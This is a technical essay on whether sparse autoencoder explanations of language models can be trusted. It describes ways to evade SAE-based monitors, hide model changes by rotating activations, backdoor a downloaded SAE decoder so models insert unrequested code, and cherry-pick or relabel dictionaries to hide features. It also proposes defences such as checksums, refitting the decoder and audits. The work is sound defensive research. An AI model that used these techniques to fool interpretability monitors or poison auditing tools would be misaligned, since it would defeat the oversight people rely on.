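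MagNet, a defence for image classifiers proposed in 2017, used autoencoders trained on ordinary images and rejected any image that they reconstructed badly. It worked against the attacks of the time, but other researchers then designed altered images to evade it, and these needed only slightly larger changes than before. Feature squeezing, the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested, failed in the same way once they adapted their attack to it. An SAE alarm may be harder to evade than MagNet, because a prompt consists of whole tokens and an attacker cannot change it by a tiny amount everywhere at once, as they can with an image. Confirming this would require a test with an attacker who knows about the alarm.

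One result suggests that making a jailbreak's code look normal might also make the jailbreak less likely to work. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that successful jailbreak prompts produced roughly the average code of unsuccessful ones. On prompts not used for the fine-tuning, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46 to 7 per cent, while general knowledge and the refusal of harmless requests hardly changed. But they changed the model and left the prompts alone, and nothing in the training rewarded the model for keeping its harmful answers. An attacker would search for prompts that produce a normal-looking code and still get a harmful answer.

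### An alarm for a changed model

A defender could also keep a trusted SAE and check its reconstruction error on each new version of the model. This would reveal some changes that no test of the outputs can.

*SliceGPT* (2024), a method for making language models smaller, relies on one such change. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors and preserves all lengths and angles. Someone adjusts the weights that produce the activations, so that each activation $h$ becomes $Qh$. Before the next block of the model uses the activation, a step called RMSNorm rescales it according to its length. As *QuaRot* (2024) points out, $Q$ doesn't affect the length, so this step works as before. The next block's input weights $W$ become $WQ^\top$, and the block computes

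$$WQ^\top Q h = W h,$$

exactly as in the original model. With the same adjustment throughout, the outputs are identical for every input.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves this and notes that such changes can generally go undetected, although one of its tests for whether two models were trained independently is robust to them. An arbitrary rotation would not cancel in models that use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, because LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), SliceGPT handles these models by first rewriting them in an equivalent form that uses RMSNorm.

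Integrated gradients with respect to the input stay the same, but an old SAE's dictionary directions no longer match the features. Roughly, for a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, each dictionary direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of the rotated activation's squared length. The 64 best-aligned of 131,072 directions each account for about 13 times as much, which adds up to 0.2, or somewhat less because they overlap. At least four fifths of the squared length would go unexplained, which a defender would notice at once.

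Reconstruction error no longer reveals the rotation once somebody retrains the SAE. If the old SAE has encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$, then an SAE with weights $W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top$ and $QW_{\text{dec}}$, and its decoder bias also rotated, gives each rotated activation $Qh$ the same code that the old SAE gave $h$. Its error is $Q(h-\hat h)$, which has the same length as $h-\hat h$. So an equally good SAE exists for the altered model, and training should find one about as good as the original. The retrained latents need new labels, which whoever supplies the new SAE can also provide.

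Instead of rotating at random, a careful attacker could make something close to the earlier swap of "law" and "medicine" in many dimensions. An orthogonal matrix can exchange two perpendicular dictionary directions and leave everything perpendicular to both in place. Other directions move only to the extent that they overlap with those two. If that overlap is no more than chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions, the swap adds only about 0.001 to the unexplained fraction. The old SAE still works and the model's outputs are unchanged, but the two labels have traded places. This estimate comes from geometry, not an experiment, and directions in a trained dictionary that lie closer to the swapped pair would move further.

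High reconstruction error can also have an innocent cause. QuaRot rotates activations so that a model can run on four-bit numbers, and an engineer who used it would raise the error without hiding anything. A defender who still has the original model can detect a rotation or a swap without the SAE by running both versions on the same texts and comparing their activations.

### What an average can hide

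SAE training minimises the average error over many activations, and researchers usually report an average too. If the unexplained fraction rises from 0.2 to 1 on one activation in a thousand, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.2008. An attacker who cares about only a few inputs can therefore go undetected. The next section describes a tampered decoder whose error barely rose.

Large activations also contribute most to the average. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how this affects SAEs for ten language models. Models produce enormous values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first one in the text. These massive activations help the model direct its attention and may carry little information about the text, but they dominate the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent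 of it.

If $w$ is the share of variance along this dominant direction, the total unexplained fraction splits into

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}} .$$

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the total is about $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The error outside that direction was about 890 times the reported error.

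This helps an attacker. If someone replaced this dictionary with one that rebuilt only the dominant direction, the unexplained share of the variance outside that direction would rise from 33 to 100 per cent, but the total variance explained would fall only from 99.96 to about 99.89 per cent.

Many published SAEs don't have this problem, because their developers rescale activations before training. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2 to 5 per cent higher than the total error. It was about twice the total error in Gemma Scope 2 and almost a hundred times the total error in Qwen Scope, though the Qwen Scope gap nearly disappeared once Delisle and Tan left out the roughly 0.8 per cent of activations with extreme lengths. Leaving out the first token reduces the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per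 cent on Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B. Reporting the error outside the dominant direction is a simple precaution, since an auditor can compute it for any SAE without retraining.

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't determine a dictionary's directions. Delisle and Tan prove this for the simplest possible signal, activations that all lie along one direction $v$. A dictionary can reconstruct these using $v$ itself, or using two directions on either side of $v$, each at an angle of 80 degrees to it. With the two directions, an activation of length 1 requires each latent to have a value of 2.9, and the components perpendicular to $v$ cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. A second dictionary can use two such directions in a perpendicular plane. Both dictionaries then have zero error, but no direction in one has an inner product above about 0.03 with any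 direction in the other.

As with "poison" in the small dictionary, an L1 penalty favours the direct solution, because its latent values sum to 1, while those of the other solutions sum to 5.8. TopK does not favour any of these solutions if both latents fit within its limit.

Trained SAEs behave this way. Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed, and ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart (a direction with an inner product of at least 0.7) in another run. Most of these latents helped rebuild the dominant direction. They look important because removing one destroys a cancellation. In the example with 80-degree angles, removing one of the two latents leaves more than eight times the squared error of removing both.

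Delisle and Tan also ranked the latents by integrated gradients, and generally accepted a set of scores only if it satisfied completeness, meaning that the scores summed to within 1 per cent of the change in loss. Even so, on GPT-2, where the SAEs explained over 99 per cent of the variance, only 7 per cent of the top 50 latents recurred in another honest training run. Someone who controls the SAE could therefore train it many times and publish the version whose list is most convenient.

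When an L1 penalty was added to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of important latents that recurred rose from 6 to 95 per cent. The reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1 per cent. A defender who compared only those two numbers would have seen almost no difference between the SAEs with unstable lists and those with stable ones.

### What a certificate covers

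Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, go beyond a measured average and prove an upper bound that covers inputs nobody has tested. They replace the activation with its reconstruction and let the model continue from there. The original model's average loss on new text is then at most the sum of these terms:

- the average loss when the model runs on reconstructions
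- the average amount by which the replacement changes the loss
- the largest possible change in loss, multiplied by how often a text needs a latent that never appeared in a separate calibration sample
- an allowance for having measured all this on a limited number of texts.

The loss is measured in bits per token, after mixing the model's predictions equally with uniform guessing to cap the loss on any token. For a public SAE at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the bound was 7.9 bits with 10,000 short texts. This is informative because uniform guessing would score 17.0. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that measuring the model's own loss directly would give a tighter bound without any SAE, but they want to find out whether the reconstructions preserve enough of the model's behaviour to support a bound.

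At layers 4 to 16 of the same model they did not, and more texts would not have helped. With reconstructions at layer 4, the model's top prediction matched the original less than 1 per cent of the time. The test may be unfair to this SAE, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 latents active for every model, while the SAE's developers designed it for 192.

The guarantee assumes that new texts are independent random draws from the same source as the measured texts. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced 15 per cent of the tokens with random ones and measured again, the bounds were still better than uniform guessing, but they were worse than guessing for sequences made entirely of random tokens. The proof doesn't apply to an attacker's text, because the attacker chooses it for its effect rather than drawing it at random from any of these sources.

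The term for unfamiliar latents wouldn't stop such a text either. For Llama, the calibration sample of 2.24 million tokens activated 99.7 per cent of the dictionary, so an attacker could use nearly any latent without leaving the approved set.

Even for texts from the assumed source, the bound limits only the average change in loss. If one text in a thousand had the largest possible change, about 17 bits, it would add only 0.017 bits to the average.

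Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their bound doesn't concern the meaning of individual latents. When they shuffled the dictionary directions so that each latent value went to the wrong one, the change in loss increased substantially for all three models they studied. Careless tampering with a decoder would therefore show up. But two codes with the same reconstruction give the model the same activation to continue from, so the "poison" and "law and medicine" codes would receive the same certificate if all their latents appeared in the calibration sample.

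## Who would manipulate a dictionary, and what could they change?

An SAE often involves more parties than an attribution map. One company may train the language model, a research group may train the SAE, a website may publish the labels, and a stranger may write the text that the SAE encodes. Each controls a different part of the explanation and would have a different reason to falsify it. The most direct evidence concerns the supplier of the SAE. When researchers altered only the decoder, three language models added an unrequested line to the programs they wrote. Someone who only chooses among honestly trained SAEs also has many opportunities to mislead, and there is no tampering to detect.

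### When the provider and the reader want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a co-operative setting with an adversarial one. A company that builds a system for diagnosing skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it, so it will make its explanations as helpful as it can. By contrast, a bank that refuses a loan produces the explanation that the applicant may use to contest the decision, so the bank gains most from an explanation that nobody can challenge, whether or not it is true.

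Bordt and colleagues describe four choices that let the bank influence an explanation openly, without attacking anything: the explanation method, the method's settings, the model (from several that are about equally accurate), and the reference data with which some methods compare the applicant. On a standard set of income records, they explained one prediction of one model with four methods. SHAP gave a high score to the first feature, while DiCE gave the highest score to the ninth. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations for a prediction on which they agreed. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to both moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

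An inspector with full access to the code could confirm that the bank had used a respectable method correctly. But she would have no grounds for objecting to the bank's choice of method, because no method gives the one correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an inspector who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly with her own data.

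Their argument concerns tables of personal data and explanations of single decisions. Direct testing is also good advice for a language model, but there are so many possible prompts that an examiner may never try the one that matters. People use SAEs partly because they hope to find what such tests miss. The conflict of interest still exists with SAEs, but it involves several parties.

| Who | Controls | Possible aim with an attribution map | Possible aim with an SAE |
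|---|---|---|---|
| Author of an input | one image or text | make an altered image look normal | switch off a latent that a monitor watches |
| Owner of the model | the weights | hide reliance on race or sex | change what a latent responds to |
| Supplier of the SAE | the encoder and decoder | no equivalent | change the model's behaviour, or leave out a direction |
| Whoever selects or labels the SAE | which SAE people see, and in what words | choose the most convenient method | avoid or rename an awkward latent |

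Someone who only writes an input has the least power over an SAE. The attacks by Li and colleagues change the sparse code for one text at a time and leave the dictionary and the labels alone. But many developers publish their SAEs, so an attacker can test inputs on the same SAE that a monitor uses. An operator could make this harder by training a private SAE, because many of its latents would differ from those of any public one, as the experiments on random seeds below show. A private SAE wouldn't stop an attack that works by moving the model's activation a long way, since its code would probably change too.

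### The owner of the model

The routine changes that owners constantly make to their models can make an SAE's labels wrong without any intent to deceive. The usual case is fine-tuning, further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained TopK SAEs on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Switching the test data from general text to conversations raised the unexplained fraction by about 5 per cent, and switching the model raised it by only another 2 to 3 per cent, for a total of 7 to 8 per cent. A defender who watched reconstruction error would have seen little sign of the fine-tuning.

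The active latents changed much more. Galichin and colleagues gave both versions of a model the same text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer. Two such activations of equal length are at least 45 per cent of that length apart. On these tokens, the latents active in both models made up only 10 to 50 per cent of those active in either. The old SAE still reconstructed the chat activation fairly well, with a squared error 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations.

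Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and argue that fine-tuning gives existing latents new uses instead of creating new directions. The overlap figures alone only weakly support this explanation. They reason that if the reconstruction is good and the latents differ, the model must have reallocated its features. But different latents can give equally good reconstructions, and a small change in the activation can change which weak latents are active, so some of the difference may come from the encoder.

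Their experiment on refusal is more convincing. Earlier research had found a single direction in a chat model's activations that largely controls whether it refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues ranked latents by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, in both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Only 5 latents were in the top 64 for both. They combined the chat model's 64 latents to approximate the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.51. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, while removing the combination made from the base model's 64 latents reduced it only to about 70 per cent. So latents that had not stood out on harmful instructions in the base model mattered for refusal in the chat model, though the experiment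 covers only this one behaviour in one small model.

After fine-tuning, a latent may respond to harmful instructions even though the dictionary file and the label written for the base model are unchanged. Comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning may not reveal the problem either. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations stay highly aligned even after substantial fine-tuning.

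A dishonest owner would want more control than drift gives. Anders and colleagues proved that the owner of an image classifier can choose most of the gradient map without changing any output on real data, but the research on fine-tuning contains no comparable result for sparse codes. In that research, the owners wanted the outputs to change, and the new uses of the latents were a by-product. The rotation described in the previous section preserves every output, but it applies the same change to all inputs, so an owner can use it to swap two labels everywhere but not to falsify the code for a chosen input without affecting the others.

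If some directions of the activation had no effect on the later layers, the owner would have a freedom closer to the one in the theorem. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the rest of the model, like the probe, uses only the first coordinate of the activation. The owner can then add anything to the second coordinate, separately for each input, and so turn "law" into "poison" without changing any output or the reconstruction error. In general, if $m$ of the $n$ directions have no effect on the later layers, the owner has complete control of the activation in those $m$ directions and none in the other $n-m$.

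The counting is almost the same as in the theorem, but an image classifier has free directions off the data surface before anyone tampers with it. A language model's activations may not, because many later layers use them. An owner might have to retrain the model to free some directions, and it is an open question how many could be freed before the model got noticeably worse.

An owner can also adapt a model to a fixed dictionary. Miller and colleagues froze the decoder of their SAE and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around it because they wanted latents they could edit without side effects. In one example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model solved the same arithmetic problem about Aquaman. Their procedure also retrained the encoder, so it isn't evidence that an owner can control the codes of someone else's SAE.

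### The supplier of the SAE

Training an SAE for a large model is expensive, and many researchers download one instead. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) tested what a dishonest supplier could do to these researchers. The attacker publishes an altered SAE for a particular model and layer, and after that has no access to the user's prompts, model or software.

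The attacker could change only the decoder. The encoder and the language model did not change, so any given activation had the same code before and after the attack. The attacker's goal was to make the model add a statement that prints "Hello World" whenever someone asked it for a program. The statement is harmless and easy to count, which makes it a good stand-in for a harmful one.

The attack worked at every layer of the three models tested. On 139 programming tasks, the median insertion rate across layers was 92.4 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, 87.8 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B and 88.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The lowest rate at any layer was 50.4 per cent. The models never added the statement with the original SAE or without an SAE.

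Ahlers and colleagues checked the quality of the altered SAEs at nine layers, where the insertion rate was 85.6 to 98.6 per cent. The squared reconstruction error rose by at most 0.49 per cent for Gemma, 2.78 per cent for Llama and 4.17 per cent for Qwen. Loss recovered hardly changed for Gemma and fell by at most about half a percentage point for Llama. For Qwen it fell by 1.11 to 16.33 points. The largest drop, from 76.81 to 60.48 per cent, would be obvious to anyone who could compare the altered SAE with the original. Someone without the original might notice nothing odd, because the unaltered Qwen SAE for an earlier layer recovered only 21.52 per cent.

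Even such a small error can control what a model writes. Suppose an honest SAE leaves an unexplained fraction of 0.2, and the altered decoder pushes every reconstruction in the same direction, at right angles to the existing error. The squared lengths of the error and the push then add, so a 0.49 per cent rise in squared error corresponds to a push of about 3 per cent of the activation's length, and a 4.17 per cent rise to about 9 per cent. Ordinary reconstruction errors are larger, but they vary from token to token, whereas this push favours the same behaviour at every token the model generates. The real push may also have been larger on programming tasks, since Ahlers and colleagues measured the error on general web text.

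A user who tested the programs would not have learned much more. For Gemma and Qwen, the median change in the share of programs that passed their tests was 1.4 points or less. For Llama, the share rose by a median of 12.2 points, so the tampered SAE would have looked like an improvement. The original SAE had already cut Llama's pass rate from 67.6 per cent without an SAE to 20.1 per cent at the median layer.

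The labels would not have revealed the attack. They depend on which texts activate a latent, which the encoder determines, so every label was as accurate after the attack as before, even though the directions attached to the latents now had a different effect on the model. In the small dictionary, the latent "law" would still be active on legal texts, but $d_1$ would point in a different direction.

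Ahlers and colleagues also tried to make the model add the statement only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and not when it gave 2023. Where this works, an examiner would find the statement only by happening to mention the right year. At one early layer of Gemma, the model added the statement in 98.6 per cent of the 2024 prompts and none of the 2023 prompts, but the method was unreliable elsewhere. Across all layers, the median share of tasks with the intended behaviour in both years was 9.0 per cent for Gemma, 10.1 per cent for Qwen and 14.0 per cent for Llama.

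All of this requires the user to feed the reconstruction back into the model. People do this when they steer a model (change some latents to influence its answer) or test how well the SAE preserves the model's performance. If they only read the code, the model continues from its own activation and never uses the decoder, so the tampered SAE has no effect on what the model writes. The SAE's codes and labels are still correct.

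Even those who steer may be able to protect themselves by adding the reconstruction error back, a common practice in work on feature circuits. If a user changes the code from $z$ to $z'$, the model then continues from

$$\hat h(z') + \big(h - \hat h(z)\big) = h + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i .$$

When the user edits nothing, the sum is zero and the model receives its original activation, whatever the decoder contains. Tampered directions matter only for the latents the user edits. This should disable the current attack, although Ahlers and colleagues did not test it. A supplier who guessed which latents people would want to steer could still corrupt those.

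The study covers one harmless statement, one kind of task and one training run per layer, with no attempt at detection. It therefore shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would go unnoticed. The attack has no real equivalent for attribution maps, because they never become part of the model's computation.

To mislead a user who only reads the sparse code, a supplier would have to alter the encoder or the labels, which Ahlers and colleagues did not change. Removing one weak latent that responds to a sensitive topic would be a more modest goal than controlling what the model writes, and by the previous section's arithmetic, it would barely affect the average error.

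### Choosing among honest SAEs

A supplier may not need to alter anything, because untampered training runs already produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both their encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared only 30 per cent of their latents for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, and 42 per cent for the smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

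Some of the unshared latents look meaningful. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest available match in another SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example to show that such latents exist. On average, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better labels.

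Suppose a company wants to publish an SAE that has no latent for some embarrassing topic. If 90 per cent of training runs produce such a latent, a company that trains nine SAEs has a 61 per cent chance of getting at least one without it. If three latents cover the topic, and each appears independently in 90 per cent of runs, only one run in 1,000 lacks all three. The company would then have to train 1,000 SAEs on average to find a suitable one, compared with ten if a single latent covered the topic.

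Whoever selects the dictionary can also choose its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents between SAEs of different sizes for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Some latents from a larger SAE improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others mostly repeated or combined what the smaller SAE already had. In the paper's example of such combinations, a small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. It needs only one latent for a blue square, so a sparsity penalty favours it, but none of its latents represents blue on its own.

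Trained SAEs contain such combinations. One latent for "Einstein" could be broken down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Someone who wanted to avoid a latent for a particular attribute could look for a size at which the SAE merges that attribute with others. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and advise researchers to try several and keep the one that suits their task. This is sensible advice for researchers, but a company under investigation could also follow it to pick a size that has no latent for an attribute it wants to hide.

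The choice of SAE architecture also matters. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every type of SAE has built-in assumptions about how a model stores concepts, and that switching to another type can reveal new concepts or hide existing ones.

A supplier can also choose the training data, and standard quality scores do little to constrain that choice. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on between 5 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often came close to the reference in loss recovered. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent at 50 million. Choosing activations for their diversity instead of at random raised the automatic score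 for label quality in 79 per cent of matched comparisons, though reconstruction tended to suffer. A supplier can therefore use data selection to raise label scores without editing the labels.

These options closely resemble the ones that Bordt and colleagues list for the bank: a method, its settings and a reference dataset. The selector of an SAE has one extra restriction. A bank could in principle choose a different attribution method for each applicant after seeing what each method shows, but whoever publishes a dictionary has to choose one for all inputs before knowing which ones people will examine. This restriction offers much less protection against manipulation if the selector knows the auditor's test texts in advance.

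Researchers disagree about how much SAEs have to vary. *Position* (2025) argues for making consistency between runs a priority, and reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This score can't be compared directly with the 30 and 42 per cent of Paulo and Belrose, but it does suggest that some of the variation is avoidable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the same regions of activation space recur even where the individual directions don't, so when a latent fails to reappear, the new SAE may be describing the same region with different directions. If so, selection often changes the labels under which information appears, and less often removes the information. A reader who searches the labels for a particular word may miss the information in either case.

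Labels are the easiest part to falsify, and they often reach the reader separately from the SAE. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, for example, takes its descriptions of latents from Neuronpedia. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a similar weakness in how models are distributed. An attacker can upload a model again with the same weights but altered software and accompanying text. Digital signatures and related defences mostly protect program and model files, and rarely cover text such as prompt templates. A list of labels is text of this kind. Anyone who doubts a label can test it by checking whether the latent activates on a few relevant texts, but nobody is likely to do this for 131,000 labels.

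### What a fixed file gives the defender

An auditor has no attribution map to examine until someone asks for an explanation. An SAE is a fixed file that already exists by then, which gives the defender several advantages.

The simplest defence is a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Ahlers and colleagues recommend publishing checksums and signatures with every SAE, along with details of its training, though they tested none of these defences. A checksum would reveal that someone had replaced a trusted SAE with a tampered copy, but it wouldn't protect against a dishonest publisher. It should also cover the labels and identify the exact version of the model they describe.

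If the publisher releases the data, settings and seed, an auditor can repeat the training and should get nearly the same file, so an altered decoder would stand out. A carefully selected seed would not, because the repeated run would reproduce the result it was selected for. To rule out selection, the auditor could choose the seed, or the publisher could commit to one before training. Honest SAEs trained with different seeds can differ greatly, so if the auditor uses a different seed, a missing latent does not by itself prove manipulation. The new SAE is still useful, since it may have a clear latent for something that the published one leaves out.

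An altered decoder can be checked without retraining the whole SAE. An auditor can keep the supplied encoder, compute the codes $z_t$ for activations $h_t$ from texts of her own, and look for the decoder that minimises

$$\sum_t \|h_t - W z_t - b\|^2 .$$

This is ordinary linear regression. The seed doesn't affect the solution, which is unique if the texts activate the latents in enough different combinations. Since Ahlers and colleagues didn't change the encoder, replacing the supplied decoder with the fitted one should remove their backdoor. No experiment has confirmed this yet, and fitting very rare latents would require a lot of text. Replacing the decoder also wouldn't repair an altered encoder.

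Auditing the dictionary once for all inputs saves the most work. If one group shows that a latent's label is wrong, or that its direction has an unexpected effect, everyone who uses the same file benefits. An auditor who checks one attribution map learns very little about the next. A dictionary audit does not cover the codes, which an attacker can still change through the input, and it goes out of date when the owner retrains the model.

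A fixed dictionary helps to find out which labels need checking again. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one unchanged SAE to versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. For each latent $f$, it calculates the drift

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0),$$

the difference between the latent's average value at the end of training and at the start. Training a new SAE for each version would mix changes in the model with the differences that random seeds produce. With the same SAE throughout, an auditor can begin with the latents that drifted most. The average may miss a latent that has acquired a new use on only a few inputs, so she should also compare the texts that activate each important latent most strongly before and after training.

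## Which measurements count as evidence that an explanation is right?

No commonly used metric is enough by itself to show that an attribution map or a dictionary is right. Each metric tests a narrower property, such as whether two maps agree or whether a label predicts when a latent is active, and a false explanation can have that property too. Researchers have learned the most by comparing explanations with those from a null case, where there is nothing learned to explain. Some popular attribution methods failed this test in 2018, and several scores for sparse autoencoders have since done poorly on it.

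| Explanation | Measurement | What a good value shows | How the explanation can still be wrong or manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Plausible looks | The map highlights what a person would look at | The model may use something else, and an attacker can aim for a normal look |
| Map | Overlap of top-ranked parts | Two maps select the same parts | Both can be wrong in the same way |
| Map | Rank correlation | Two maps put the parts in a similar order | Both can be wrong in the same way |
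| Map | Deletion test | Removing high-scoring parts changes the output most | The model's owner can control how it responds to altered inputs |
| SAE | Reconstruction error | The weighted directions add up to nearly the whole activation | Other directions can add up to the same activation |
| SAE | Sparsity | A few latents are enough for each activation | Latents that mix concepts can make a code sparser |
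| SAE | Loss recovered | The model predicts almost as well from reconstructions | The average hides rare failures, and different codes can have the same reconstruction |
| SAE | Automated label score | The label predicts when the latent is active | The dictionary direction can be random or altered |
| SAE | Agreement across seeds | Training finds similar directions again | Every run can make the same mistake |
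| SAE | Effect of ablating a latent | Removing the direction changes the output | The label can be false, and other directions have effects too |

Overlap and rank correlation compare maps only with each other. A method that gave every image the same map, bright in the middle and dark at the edges, would score perfectly on both.

A deletion test compares the map with the model. The tester removes parts of the input in order of their scores and measures how quickly the output changes. Heo and colleagues used this test to show that their manipulated maps were false, but it can also confirm a false map. In the loan example, the bank's manipulated score had weights of 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax, and the large terms cancelled for every real applicant. If a tester changes an income of 1 to 0 and leaves the tax alone, the large terms no longer cancel and the score moves by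 400.1. Deleting gender moves it by only 0.9, so the test supports the false map. Removing income and tax together would change the score by only 0.1.

### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that explains what the classifier has learned should change substantially in both cases.

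Randomizing the layers nearest the output changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. It barely changed those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The guided backpropagation maps still outlined the object, so anyone judging them by appearance would have trusted them, but an edge detector produces similar outlines without using the classifier.

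The test can rule out a method, but it can't show that a map is right. Heo and colleagues produced false maps by changing the network's weights, and those maps would presumably pass because they depend on the weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. Some versions had random weights throughout, some kept the trained word vectors, and others were the models as they were before training. As a control, they also gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed any stable connection between the text and the activations.

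A language model labeled 100 latents sampled from each SAE. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and it used each label to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the label scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and randomized versions. The label scores separated the two versions better in the smallest models.

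A label for a random network can be correct without describing anything the model learned. Such a network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so an SAE can find a latent that is active only on the word "file". The label "the word 'file'" then earns a high score, but it describes only the text. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, while latents in the randomized models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

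Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, gave the same explanation for the similar scores. One noted that the three sample latents they had seen from the random models were all single-token latents, which are the easiest to label. The same commenter quoted a 2023 experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the latents that weren't tied to single tokens. The commenters mostly blamed the scoring method, not SAEs. This seems fair, but people who publish an SAE often use the same kind of score as evidence of its quality.

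Other measurements do separate trained models from random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs trained with the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialized copy. It measures how unevenly leverage is spread across each SAE's directions, where a direction's leverage is roughly how hard it is to replace with the others. Leverage was more uneven for the trained model in all ten layers tested. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it shows that the dictionary as a whole reflects training but not that any particular latent is right.

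### Randomizing the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomized part of the SAE. They made three kinds of crippled SAE:

- In the first, the dictionary directions were random and never changed, and only the encoder learned.
- In the second, the directions started at random and could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.
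- In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, and the SAE learned only its thresholds and decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues compared these with ordinary SAEs on two tasks as well as on reconstruction. In the probing task, a classifier has to detect a concept, such as a film review's sentiment, from the single best latent. In the editing task, the researcher copies some latent values from one subject to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still state that people there speak French. These are the average scores for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 were active per token:

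| Score | Fully trained | Random directions | Directions kept near a random start | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

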